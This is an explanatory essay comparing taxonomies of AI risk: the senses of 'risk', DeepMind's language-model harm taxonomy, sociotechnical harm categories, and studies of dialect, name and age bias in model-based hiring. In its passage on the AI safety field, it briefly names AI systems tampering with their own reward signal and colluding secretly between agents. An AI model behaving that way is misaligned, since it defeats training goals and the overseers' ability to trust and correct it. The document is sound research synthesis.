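# Social harms and catastrophic risks from large language models: how each is classified, and whether they can be ranked or combined

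## Harm, risk and the purpose of a taxonomy

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have written many lists of ways these models, and artificial intelligence (AI) more generally, could hurt people. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 74 such classifications, all but five of them from after 2020. Some lists cover social harms, such as discrimination, false information, loss of privacy and job loss. Others cover catastrophes, up to human extinction, and a few try to cover both. The lists are hard to compare or merge because they use "risk" in different senses and sort risks by different principles.

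A language model is a statistical model of text, trained on a very large collection of writing, such as books and web pages, to assign a probability to any sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* that, strictly speaking, the model outputs a probability distribution, and a program generates text by drawing tokens from it. Changing the prompt, the text that the user enters, is often enough to switch a model from translation to legal questions or computer code, so one model can contribute to very different harms. If its training text contained slurs, home addresses and medical myths, it can reproduce all of them. An employer can use it to screen job applicants, and a fraudster can use it to write scam emails. If enough firms adopt it, some of their staff may lose work.

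### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to take, and the answer is well above the safe dose. The hazard, or source of possible harm, is a model that gives wrong doses. The harm is a setback to a person, group or institution, in this case the injury to a user who follows the advice. The risk is the possibility of that injury, described by its likelihood and severity. A hazard can exist for years without causing harm because users read the packet or ask a pharmacist. The risk can also grow without any change to the model, if millions more people start asking it about doses.

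Engineers distinguish hazard from risk because they call for different measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an industrial process that uses flammable materials. Replacing them with non-flammable ones removes the hazard. Isolating ignition sources or installing fire-extinguishing equipment lowers the risk but leaves the hazard in place. Engineers have good reason to prefer replacement, because an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire as long as the flammable material is there. For the chatbot, replacement might mean copying doses from a checked drug database instead of generating them, and the equivalent of the fire extinguisher might be a warning beside each answer. Replacement is harder for a model that answers questions on every subject, because its developer cannot list in advance all the questions to which a false answer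 could injure someone.

### Four senses of "risk"

Writers on AI often use "risk" more loosely than this. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four senses:

- An unwanted event that may occur. People who call power-seeking AI "a major existential risk" use the word this way.
- The cause of such an event, as in the claim that insufficient testing is a significant risk when companies deploy AI.
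- The probability of the event: "the risk of an incorrect answer is about 5%".
- The expected value of the event, which is its probability multiplied by its severity.

These distinctions predate the debate about language models. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) listed the same four meanings of "risk" and added a fifth from decision theory. People easily switch between these meanings in ordinary speech, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with smoking: lung cancer is a risk that smokers face, smoking is itself a health risk, and the risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50%. The use of "risk" to mean expected value entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

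Kasirzadeh illustrates the fourth sense with a medical chatbot. If the probability of incorrect advice is 1% and the average cost of a medical liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer leads to a claim. If only one wrong answer in a hundred injured a patient and led to a claim, the expected cost would be 0.01 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $50. A model's error rate measures the hazard, but the risk also depends on what people do with the errors.

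Analysts also have to choose a unit of severity, and the measure of risk depends on that choice. Accident analysts commonly count deaths. The harm from an overdose can be measured in both lives and money. If a chatbot demeans a religious group but causes no deaths, an analyst who counts only deaths will put its expected harm at zero.

Hansson's fifth sense of "risk" matters for comparing social harms with catastrophes. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available. A developer can put thousands of medical questions to a model and count the errors. Nobody can run that test for human extinction, and Kasirzadeh notes that data for unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable. The difference is one of degree, since people rarely know a probability for certain outside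 textbook cases with dice and coins. Still, a measured error rate is very different from an expert's guess about extinction, even when both are given as percentages.

A list that mixes causes, hazards and harms counts one problem several times. For example, a list might include "insufficient testing", "false medical advice" and "injury to patients", but for the user who took too much painkiller, these are the cause, the hazard and the harm of a single accident. An analyst who assigned a $5,000 loss to each entry and added them up would report a loss of $15,000 when the actual loss was $5,000.

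Published lists contain overlaps of this kind. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), the longer report behind the 2022 paper, lists the spreading of false or misleading information as one entry and material harm from it, for instance in medicine, as the next. The overdose belongs under both. In the classification by Slattery and colleagues, it would fit at least three categories: false information, overreliance on AI, and lack of capability or robustness. They state that their categories of harm are not mutually exclusive. Their database holds 1,725 entries drawn from 74 documents, which describe far fewer separate dangers. This overlap doesn't matter when someone searches the database for a topic, but adding up the entries would count some harms more than once.

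Using one word for two different problems is just as easy a mistake to make. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training text, or to freedom from government surveillance. "Hazard" also has a narrower use in Weidinger and colleagues' term "information hazards", which covers risks from private or sensitive information that a model leaks or infers.

### What a taxonomy is for

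A taxonomy sorts risks into named categories by a stated principle. One use is to find risks that existing frameworks omit. Slattery and colleagues divide AI risks into 24 subdomains and find that the frameworks they reviewed cover 8 on average, with a range from 1 to 20. Only 7% include risks from many AI systems interacting, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. A company that bases its safety plan on an average framework therefore leaves out two thirds of the subdomains, perhaps without noticing.

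Another use of a taxonomy is to assign work. Weidinger and colleagues trace groups of risks to the point in a model's development or use where they begin. For example, the leak of a home address begins in the training text, so the people who assemble that text can remove the address. Others can act later by changing the training method or limiting access to the model. The 2021 report warns that the point of origin is only a partial guide, since a fix further downstream is sometimes more practical. It also notes that methods that reduce toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups, which is a reason to consider the whole list when working on one risk. The report places much of the responsibility on the organisations that train the models, partly because few outsiders have the access needed to assess the risks.

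Lawmakers also have an interest in shared categories. The Trade and Technology Council, a forum of the United States and the European Union, called common terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for managing AI risk across borders. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their database to make vague legal terms such as "high-risk AI systems" more specific. It may be too early for that, because they have not yet tested whether independent users would put a new risk into the same category, and a regulator would want to know that before attaching legal duties to the categories.

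### Principles of sorting

Authors can sort the same risks in several ways, and the overdose ends up in a different place each time.

Slattery and colleagues classify risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. The overdose could be classified as an accident caused by an AI system after release, but one could equally blame the managers who released the chatbot without testing it on doses. An "other" category, which contains 21% of the coded risks, covers cases where the source is ambiguous or lies in the interaction between people and the system.

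Sorting by type of harm groups cases by what happens to the victim, such as injury, unfair treatment, loss of privacy or loss of income. Another option is to sort by who or what is hurt, as *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) does. Foundation models are large models that others adapt to many tasks. Under this scheme, the overdose is a harm to an individual. If many such cases led people to distrust all medical advice, that harm would be social. Environmental damage from the electricity the model uses would be a harm to the biosphere.

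Scale usually separates social harms from existential risks. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to Kasirzadeh, writers draw this line by scope and severity, meaning how far the damage reaches and whether civilisation could recover. A "catastrophic" risk need not be existential, and sources set different thresholds for it.

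Weidinger and colleagues mark each risk as "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, and as "anticipated" if it has yet to appear but seems likely enough to merit attention. They expect risks to move from the second group to the first. In the 2021 report, they left out risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, as well as any that required superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They finished the report in summer 2021, so some of the risks they left out as distant may no longer be distant.

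In practice, authors mix these principles. The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues has one area for misinformation, in which a model produces falsehoods without anyone intending it, and another for malicious uses, which includes deliberate disinformation campaigns. The same false sentence could fall into either area, depending on intent. A third area covers harms from systems that converse with users, so it is defined by the type of product. Mixing principles is reasonable if the aim is to direct each problem to the people who can fix it, but it makes the areas poor units for counting or comparing harm.

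Sorting risks into categories also does not show which category matters most. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of the risks in their database, or the interactions between them. More than 75% of the frameworks discuss failures of AI system safety and 3% discuss AI welfare. These figures measure how often authors wrote about each risk, and they are a poor substitute for likelihood or severity because authors may copy one another or neglect something important. The second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence supported by more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls for an understanding of the "mechanisms, severity, and likelihood" of risks, in a passage that the security association ASIS quotes. A good taxonomy can describe mechanisms, but estimating likelihood requires evidence from outside the taxonomy,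 and assessing severity requires a judgement about which harms are worse.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Most of the classifications of social harm draw on AI ethics, a research community centred on injustice and on harms that AI already causes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both of which began in 2018. These papers deal with biased algorithms, working conditions, environmental costs, and people who have no way to contest an automated decision. Their authors often favour participatory methods, in which people affected by a system help to shape it.

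AI safety research focuses on the dangers of capable systems, including dangers not yet observed. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled their sample from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Typical subjects are systems that tamper with their own reward signal (the score that training pushes them to raise), secret collusion between AI agents, and attacks that make a model misbehave. Much of the technical work involves interpreting a model's internal computations. Kasirzadeh attributes part of the divide between the safety and ethics communities to the fact that discussions of existential risk developed around agents that pursue goals, while ethics researchers looked at a broader range of AI. The divide is also partly philosophical, since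 several prominent writers on existential risk hold views that some ethics researchers find problematic or irrelevant, such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Not every researcher in the two communities fits these descriptions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to say that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. Both communities work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though most papers from each do not engage with the other's arguments.

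The best-known taxonomy of social harms, the 2021 report, draws on literature from both AI ethics and AI safety. All 23 of its authors listed an affiliation with DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, and three also listed a university. For the long-term risks it leaves out, the report refers readers to safety research, including a 2021 paper by Zac Kenton, who was one of the 23, and colleagues. The shorter version appeared at FAccT.

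Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another of the 23, later wrote about existential risk, citing a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that his worries about existential risk "are different" from the ethical concerns of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes both Hinton and Kasirzadeh, along with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their criticism of exaggerated claims about AI.

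## How AI ethics researchers classify social harms from language models

Language models grew quickly around 2020, and some of the first lists of their social harms came out of a debate about that growth. Google's BERT model had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021 Google also had Switch-C, which had about 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it repeats patterns of words according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning.

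### Harms that grow with size

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses environmental harm. It cites an estimate that a single training run of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. It objects to how this harm is distributed as well as to its size. The Maldives will likely be underwater by 2100, yet nobody was building models of comparable size in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Maldivians would share the climate damage from large English models and get little of the benefit.

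Bender and colleagues also argue that a huge collection of web pages can still be a narrow sample of humanity. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an earlier model, on pages that users of the website Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering narrows the sample further. To clean the training text for Switch-C, developers removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes a lot of pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. Bender and colleagues conclude that each step favours people whose views already dominate. They add that some datasets are now too large for anyone to document after they are built, which leaves people harmed by their contents without recourse.

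Another group of harms comes from how readers interpret a model's text. People are used to language that someone meant, so when they read fluent text from a machine, they assume someone meant that too. They may then trust it too much, or fail to notice that someone is using a model to mass-produce propaganda. Bender and colleagues also claim that language models do not understand language at all. That claim is contested, but the argument about readers doesn't depend on it, because a fluent wrong answer can mislead people whether or not the model understands language.

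"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also lists misdirected research as a downside of large language models. It reports that about 26% of papers sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cite BERT, and suggests that much of this effort probably went into raising test scores rather than building systems that work for more languages.

### Six areas and 21 risks

Bender and colleagues were arguing against ever-larger models, so they did not need to categorize every harm. The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which cites them repeatedly, is meant to be comprehensive. To build it, DeepMind researchers from several disciplines first held workshops to foresee risks. They then reviewed literature to find risks they had missed, drawing on gender studies, political science, technical benchmarks, civil society reports and news articles.

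The 2021 report and the 2022 paper each state a total of 21 risks in six areas. The 2022 paper's headings list only 20, because it merges some of the report's entries and splits another. This table uses the 2022 names and labels.

| Area | Mechanism | Example risk | Label in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text | Worse answers for speakers of some languages and dialects | Observed |
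| Information hazards | The model leaks sensitive information or infers it correctly | Revealing a private phone number | Observed |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives false, misleading or poor information | Bad medical or legal advice that injures someone | Observed |
| Malicious uses | A person uses the model to cause harm | Personalised email scams | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Conversation with a human-like system deceives people or makes them vulnerable | Relying on a chatbot where this is unsafe | Anticipated |
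| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Widely used applications help some groups and hurt others | Imitations that make creative work less profitable | Anticipated |

Harms in the first area arise when training works as developers intended. Training rewards a model for matching its training text, so if that text is full of stereotypes, a model that matches it more closely will reproduce them more faithfully.

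Misinformation has a different cause. A language model learns which words tend to go together, and a likely sentence can be false, so cleaning the training text would not fully solve the problem. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate this in the 2021 report with a model trained only on true sentences, including "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may still give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which was not in its training text and may be false.

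A model can expose private information by repeating details it memorised or by inferring them, and the two may look the same to the victim. Both are classified as information hazards. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2 estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies from the training data, and some of these contained personal information. A model can also infer private traits, such as a user's religion or sexual orientation, from patterns in what the user writes. Removing someone's details from the training text helps with memorisation but doesn't prevent inference, which relies on data about other people.

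Malicious uses are caused by a person's intention to do harm, and the model makes that harm cheaper to carry out. Sending a million scam emails was already cheap, but a human had to talk to anyone who replied, which was expensive. Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to handle several rounds of that conversation, which would let fraudsters find gullible victims at lower cost.

The interaction area is based on psychological evidence that people respond socially to a chatbot that seems human, even when they know it isn't. In one study, participants disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Some people may confide in a chatbot because they know it is a machine and don't fear being judged, so a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" would not remove the whole risk.

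The last of the six areas is the loosest grouping, covering electricity use, job quality, artists' incomes and unequal internet access. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are more indirect and depend on commercial and social factors outside the model. They say the evidence is mixed and that the contribution of language models is hard to separate from everything else happening in an economy.

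### What "observed" and "anticipated" mean

In the 2022 paper, ten of the listed risks carry the label "anticipated":

- inferring sensitive information;
- helping to write malicious code;
- fraud and targeted manipulation by criminals;
- illegitimate surveillance and censorship;
- overreliance on human-like systems;
- exploiting users' trust to obtain private information;
- manipulation of users by the system itself;
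- greater inequality and worse jobs;
- damage to creative work;
- unequal access to the benefits.

Every risk in the discrimination and misinformation areas was already "observed".

A harm can be labelled "observed" on the basis of a test, even if nobody was hurt. One piece of evidence for harmful medical advice is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether an imaginary patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". The answer is alarming and establishes a hazard, but no real patient was involved. Conversely, Weidinger and colleagues still marked disinformation as "anticipated" in 2021, even though automated submissions had swamped a public consultation on internet regulation in the United States in 2017.

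By 2022 they had moved it to "observed", largely on evidence already in the earlier report, such as a student's GPT-3-generated blog post that reached first place on the news site Hacker News. Unequal access to benefits moved from "observed" in 2021 to "anticipated" in 2022. So the labels depend partly on a judgement about which evidence counts. An analyst who treated them as measurements, for instance by giving observed risks a probability of 1 and anticipated risks a lower one, would be reading too much into them.

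They are also dated, since the evidence concerns models such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, and the conference paper appeared in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Anticipated" describes what these researchers had found by then, so it doesn't mean that a risk is still hypothetical in 2026.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

Weidinger and colleagues cover only the risks of operating a language model. They exclude upstream harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data and harms in hardware supply chains. They also exclude the environmental harm from training, which was the first concern of Bender and colleagues. Operation also uses energy, and the chipmaker Nvidia claimed that running models, rather than training them, accounts for 80–90% of machine-learning computation. But good figures for the energy used in operation were scarce, so much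 of the paper's evidence on environmental harm still comes from training, such as the estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Weidinger and colleagues also exclude risks that depend on a specific application, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy, but make an exception for general conversational systems. They leave out models that combine language with images or robotics. Like the 2021 report, they also leave out longer-term risks, including those from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks). The 2021 report notes that it also omits the benefits of language models, which are needed to judge whether a given use does more good than harm.

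These limits are sensible for a paper on a new technology, but they leave few catastrophic risks in the taxonomy to compare with the social harms.

### Sorting by who is hurt and how

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) start from the people affected rather than the model in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. A sociotechnical harm arises from a technical system and its social setting together. The paper covers search engines, face recognition, hiring software and price-setting algorithms as well as language models.

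They searched a database of computing research, which gave them 85 articles, and added 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-profit and professional organisations. After excluding 38, they had 172. Two researchers recorded how each source described harm. The team then grouped the descriptions, merging "physical harm" with "physical injury", for example, and repeated the grouping three times. They ended up with five types:

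- Representational harms, in which a system reflects unjust beliefs about social groups, for instance by stereotyping or erasing them.
- Allocative harms, in which a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups.
- Quality-of-service harms, in which a system works less well for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harms, in which technology damages relations between people or communities, as when someone uses it to stalk a former partner.
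- Social system harms, which affect society as a whole, such as growing inequality or environmental damage.

The types run roughly from harm to individuals to harm to society as a whole, though a single case can do damage at several levels. Unlike the 2022 taxonomy, this one has no separate category for malice. Interpersonal harm can come from an abuser who uses software to harass someone or from a carelessly designed product that exposes someone to harassment. This suits an analyst who wants to know what victims go through, but it drops a distinction that matters to someone deciding whether to redesign a product or call the police.

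Both taxonomies depend heavily on what researchers have thought to write about. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie et al., 2024) draws instead on records of incidents. This ties its categories to what people have reported, which should help capture harms that academics overlook. However, incident records miss any harm that goes unnoticed or unreported.

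### An example: wrong advice about benefits

Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. A woman types her question in a minority dialect. The chatbot misreads a phrase about who lives in her home and wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify. She believes the answer and never applies, so she goes without the money.

An investigator following Bender and colleagues would check whether the training text included writing by people who write as the user does, and whether the developers kept a record of what they collected. Bender and colleagues' argument about fluent text also helps explain why she believed the answer. But their critique is about large models in general, and it would give the city little help in listing the harms of this service.

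The case falls into at least three areas of Weidinger and colleagues' scheme. The model performs worse in her dialect, which is a form of discrimination. It gives false advice that costs her money, which is a misinformation harm. If the chatbot's human-like manner made her trust it too much, that is an interaction harm. Each classification suggests a different fix: training on more text in the dialect, quoting the official rules in answers, or sending uncertain cases to a member of staff.

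The 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues also gives a reason why the city might never find out. People who speak a dialect often switch to the standard language to get better results from a machine, so developers see only the rephrased questions and miss the poor performance. Weidinger and colleagues add that anti-discrimination law often doesn't cover traits such as social class or educational background, so a user whose language reflects those traits may have no effective legal remedy.

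Their taxonomy tends to obscure the welfare office's role in the harm. The city may have closed its telephone line when it launched the chatbot, or made appeals difficult. Those decisions turn a misread phrase into a lost income, but they are part of the specific application, which the taxonomy mostly excludes.

Shelby and colleagues would classify the poor performance as a quality-of-service harm and the lost benefit as an allocative harm. Their examples of lost opportunity include a system that wrongly denies welfare benefits to people of colour. They also count as harms the extra work of dealing with a system that fails people like her and the feeling that the service was not meant for her. The other scheme has no separate heading for either. But an engineer could not use Shelby and colleagues' categories to tell whether the error came from the training text, an outdated rule or the city's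 own software.

Their emphasis on differences between groups can hide a rise in total errors. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions in the standard language and gets 50 wrong, then answers 1,000 in the dialect and gets 200 wrong. The gap between the error rates is 15 percentage points, and 250 people have received wrong advice. If an update then raises the errors in the standard language to 200, the gap and the quality-of-service harm disappear, but 400 people receive wrong advice. An analyst would have to measure both the gap and the amount of misinformation to notice the unfairness before the update and the worse service after it.

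An incident database might contain none of this, because the woman thinks she got a correct answer and has nothing to report. The case would probably be discovered only if an adviser or a journalist tested the chatbot in the dialect and compared its answers with the rules.

### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious complaint is that the categories overlap. Bender and colleagues mention the phrase "women doctors", which can suggest that a doctor is normally a man. Weidinger and colleagues use it as an example of exclusionary norms, which they keep separate from stereotypes, but Shelby and colleagues take the example from them and classify it as stereotyping. An artist who loses income to machine-made imitations falls under socioeconomic harms in one taxonomy and allocative harms in the other.

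Shelby and colleagues accept that there are grey areas and advise readers to consider several dimensions of a case, not just one. They found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed, so the overlap seems to come from the subject itself and not just from careless sorting. This supports using the taxonomies as checklists, since the city is better off if the benefits case appears under three categories, but it doesn't support adding the categories together.

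A more serious criticism is that a list of model risks takes harm out of its social context. Shelby and colleagues say that taxonomies built around a model help people who work on that model but are less useful to people who build products from several models, because much of the harm depends on the setting in which a product is used. Bender and colleagues similarly point out that an auditor must know in advance which social categories matter. Many audits begin with the categories that American law protects, so they could easily miss caste in India or the dialect in the benefits example.

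Weidinger and colleagues reply that developers must start work before anyone knows all the uses of a model. They also recommend fieldwork with affected communities and say that the model should not be studied in isolation. That answers part of the criticism, but it leaves the study of context to later work. Sorting harms by human experience doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Shelby and colleagues relied mainly on academic literature, which they acknowledge reflects largely Eurocentric views and leaves out much of what community campaigners have written. They also worry that any fixed list, including theirs, can stop people from imagining harms that aren't on it.

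Critics can also question the lists because companies have an interest in which harms look important and which look fixable. DeepMind produced one of the lists, and the taxonomy of sociotechnical harms has eleven authors, eight of whom listed a Google affiliation. Timnit Gebru experienced this tension directly as co-lead of an ethics team at Google. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper she had written with Bender, and the conference accepted the paper nine days later.

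There is a reasonable case for involving developers anyway. Besides the problem of outsiders' access, Weidinger and colleagues argue that products followed research so quickly that third parties had little time to act. They also place much of the responsibility on organisations like their own, which would be unlikely in a public relations exercise.

Still, the two groups of researchers differ in outlook. Bender and colleagues want developers to collect only as much text as they can document, which could mean not building the largest models. The 2021 report says there are feasible ways to mitigate every risk it lists, and most of its proposals would improve a model that someone has already decided to build. It acknowledges that some applications, such as certain surveillance tools, may be unacceptable even when they work perfectly, and the 2022 paper adds that developers may be unable to give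 strong enough assurances for some high-stakes uses. These differences don't prove that an employer shaped the conclusions, but they suggest that a city deciding whether to use a benefits chatbot should also ask people who have no stake in the answer, including some who speak the dialect.

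## Discrimination

A language model can discriminate by dividing jobs or other opportunities unfairly between groups (allocative harm), portraying a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way (representational harm), or serving some groups worse than others (quality-of-service harm).

Suppose a warehouse company uses a language model to summarize each job application and recommend for or against an interview. One applicant writes her cover letter in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar. If the model misinterprets a sentence and leaves her two years as a shift supervisor out of the summary, she receives worse service than someone who writes in standard English. If the summary describes her as "unsophisticated" because of her dialect, that is a representational harm. If the model recommends against interviewing her but recommends an equally qualified applicant who writes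 in standard English, that is an allocative harm.

These harms often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. The recruiter might ignore the insulting summary and interview her. Or the model might interpret every word correctly and produce a polite summary but still recommend against her, which a company that checks only for offensive language would miss.

### How a model acquires these faults

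*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri et al., 2024) traces language models' prejudice against speakers of African American English to stereotypes in web pages used as training data, including parodies of how Black Americans speak. Developers filter out a lot of open racism because they know to look for it, but a parody of a dialect can easily get through because it may contain no slur.

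Some languages also have too little training text. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers, but nobody had systematically created labelled training data for it. Models can also get rare facts wrong. GPT-3 often answered "America" when the correct answer was a place that seldom appeared in its training text, such as a town in Namibia. A screening model with this fault could misstate the name of an applicant's small college.

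Developers then adjust the model in post-training, using examples of good answers and often human ratings of the model's own answers. Raters can mark down an openly racist answer, but Hofmann and colleagues note that the common rating datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and standard English alike. Post-training can also make a bias worse. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training and found that eight became less favourable to older applicants. They could examine the intermediate versions of one model, Olmo, and found that the bias grew when developers trained it on example answers.

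In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated tweets in African American English more negatively than standard English tweets with the same meaning, and the gap grew when they rated the two versions side by side. The gap did not consistently grow in some other versions of Llama, one of the three models. Still, a company that asks a model to rank applicants against each other may get more biased results than one that has it assess each applicant separately.

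### Tests of dialect

Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and paired each with a standard English translation ("I am so happy..."). They also used unpaired tweets. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they then asked 12 models, the newest being GPT-4, to describe the person who would say such a thing.

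Several of the models associated AAE with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". The models also tended to match AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

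Training on human ratings seemed to hide the models' bias against African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained without human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with them. They scored the traits each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the score rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt instead contained text in African American English, the score went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. A developer who tested only prompts that named the group would have thought the bias was nearly gone.

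Later work supports the finding on dialect but is less clear about named groups. *Aligning to What?* (2025) repeated the probe with other models, and all of them had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group. Kondapally and colleagues found that the bias got worse when they labelled the dialect. They also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons.

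### Tests of names and age

Hiring tests that signal race through names give quite different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and matched them with about 6,000 real American job adverts. Each model gave a yes or no to every applicant in 24,024 pairs.

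The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, selected only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. For comparison, a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results were not significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while the later Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

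Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023, which is little evidence of how the earlier generation behaved. They also point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is no fairer than the old one, since people are still rejected because of their race or gender.

These results are compatible with the dialect studies, because a name and a dialect are different cues. Developers who know about the classic experiments with names may have corrected for names but not for dialect. The applicant to the warehouse company could gain slightly from her name and lose from the way she writes.

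Age may be another neglected cue. Bone and colleagues had their ten models choose between two fictitious candidates in each of 760 comparisons across 76 graduate occupations. The candidates varied in race, gender and graduation year. Like the newer models in the test by Gao and colleagues, the ten models tended to prefer Black and female applicants. But after post-training, all ten were less likely to choose candidates over 45 than candidates of 35 or under, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Most earlier audits had looked at race and gender, so developers had less reason to notice the age bias.

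Race, gender and age mostly have small effects on individual decisions. In the post-trained models, they together explained 1.6% of the variation in callback rates, while the fit between candidate and job explained 16.5%.

### From tests to real decisions

None of these experiments observed a real hiring decision, and a real court would have more evidence than a tweet in a murder case. Gao and colleagues required one-word answers and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. The models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were smaller, cheaper ones. An employer with thousands of applications might well choose the same models, but the results may not hold for the companies' best models. Bone and colleagues used short profiles rather than full CVs. In practice, a recruiter may also overrule the model, which could reduce the bias or add to it.

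Results from hiring may not carry over to other decisions either. Gao and colleagues cite research on credit markets in which machine-learning models predicted more accurately but widened disparities between racial groups.

The best evidence on real screening comes from older software that is not a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through online games. The records cover 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Over all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

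When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A language model with an average gap of zero, like GPT-5.4-mini, might likewise favor white names for some jobs and Black names for others.

Court cases may produce more evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a large vendor of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older job applicants. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true.

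### A stereotype without a traceable loss

The warehouse recruiter might ignore the summary that calls the applicant "unsophisticated", then interview and hire her without her ever seeing it. The taxonomies would still classify the summary as a representational harm, although it is hard to name anything she has lost.

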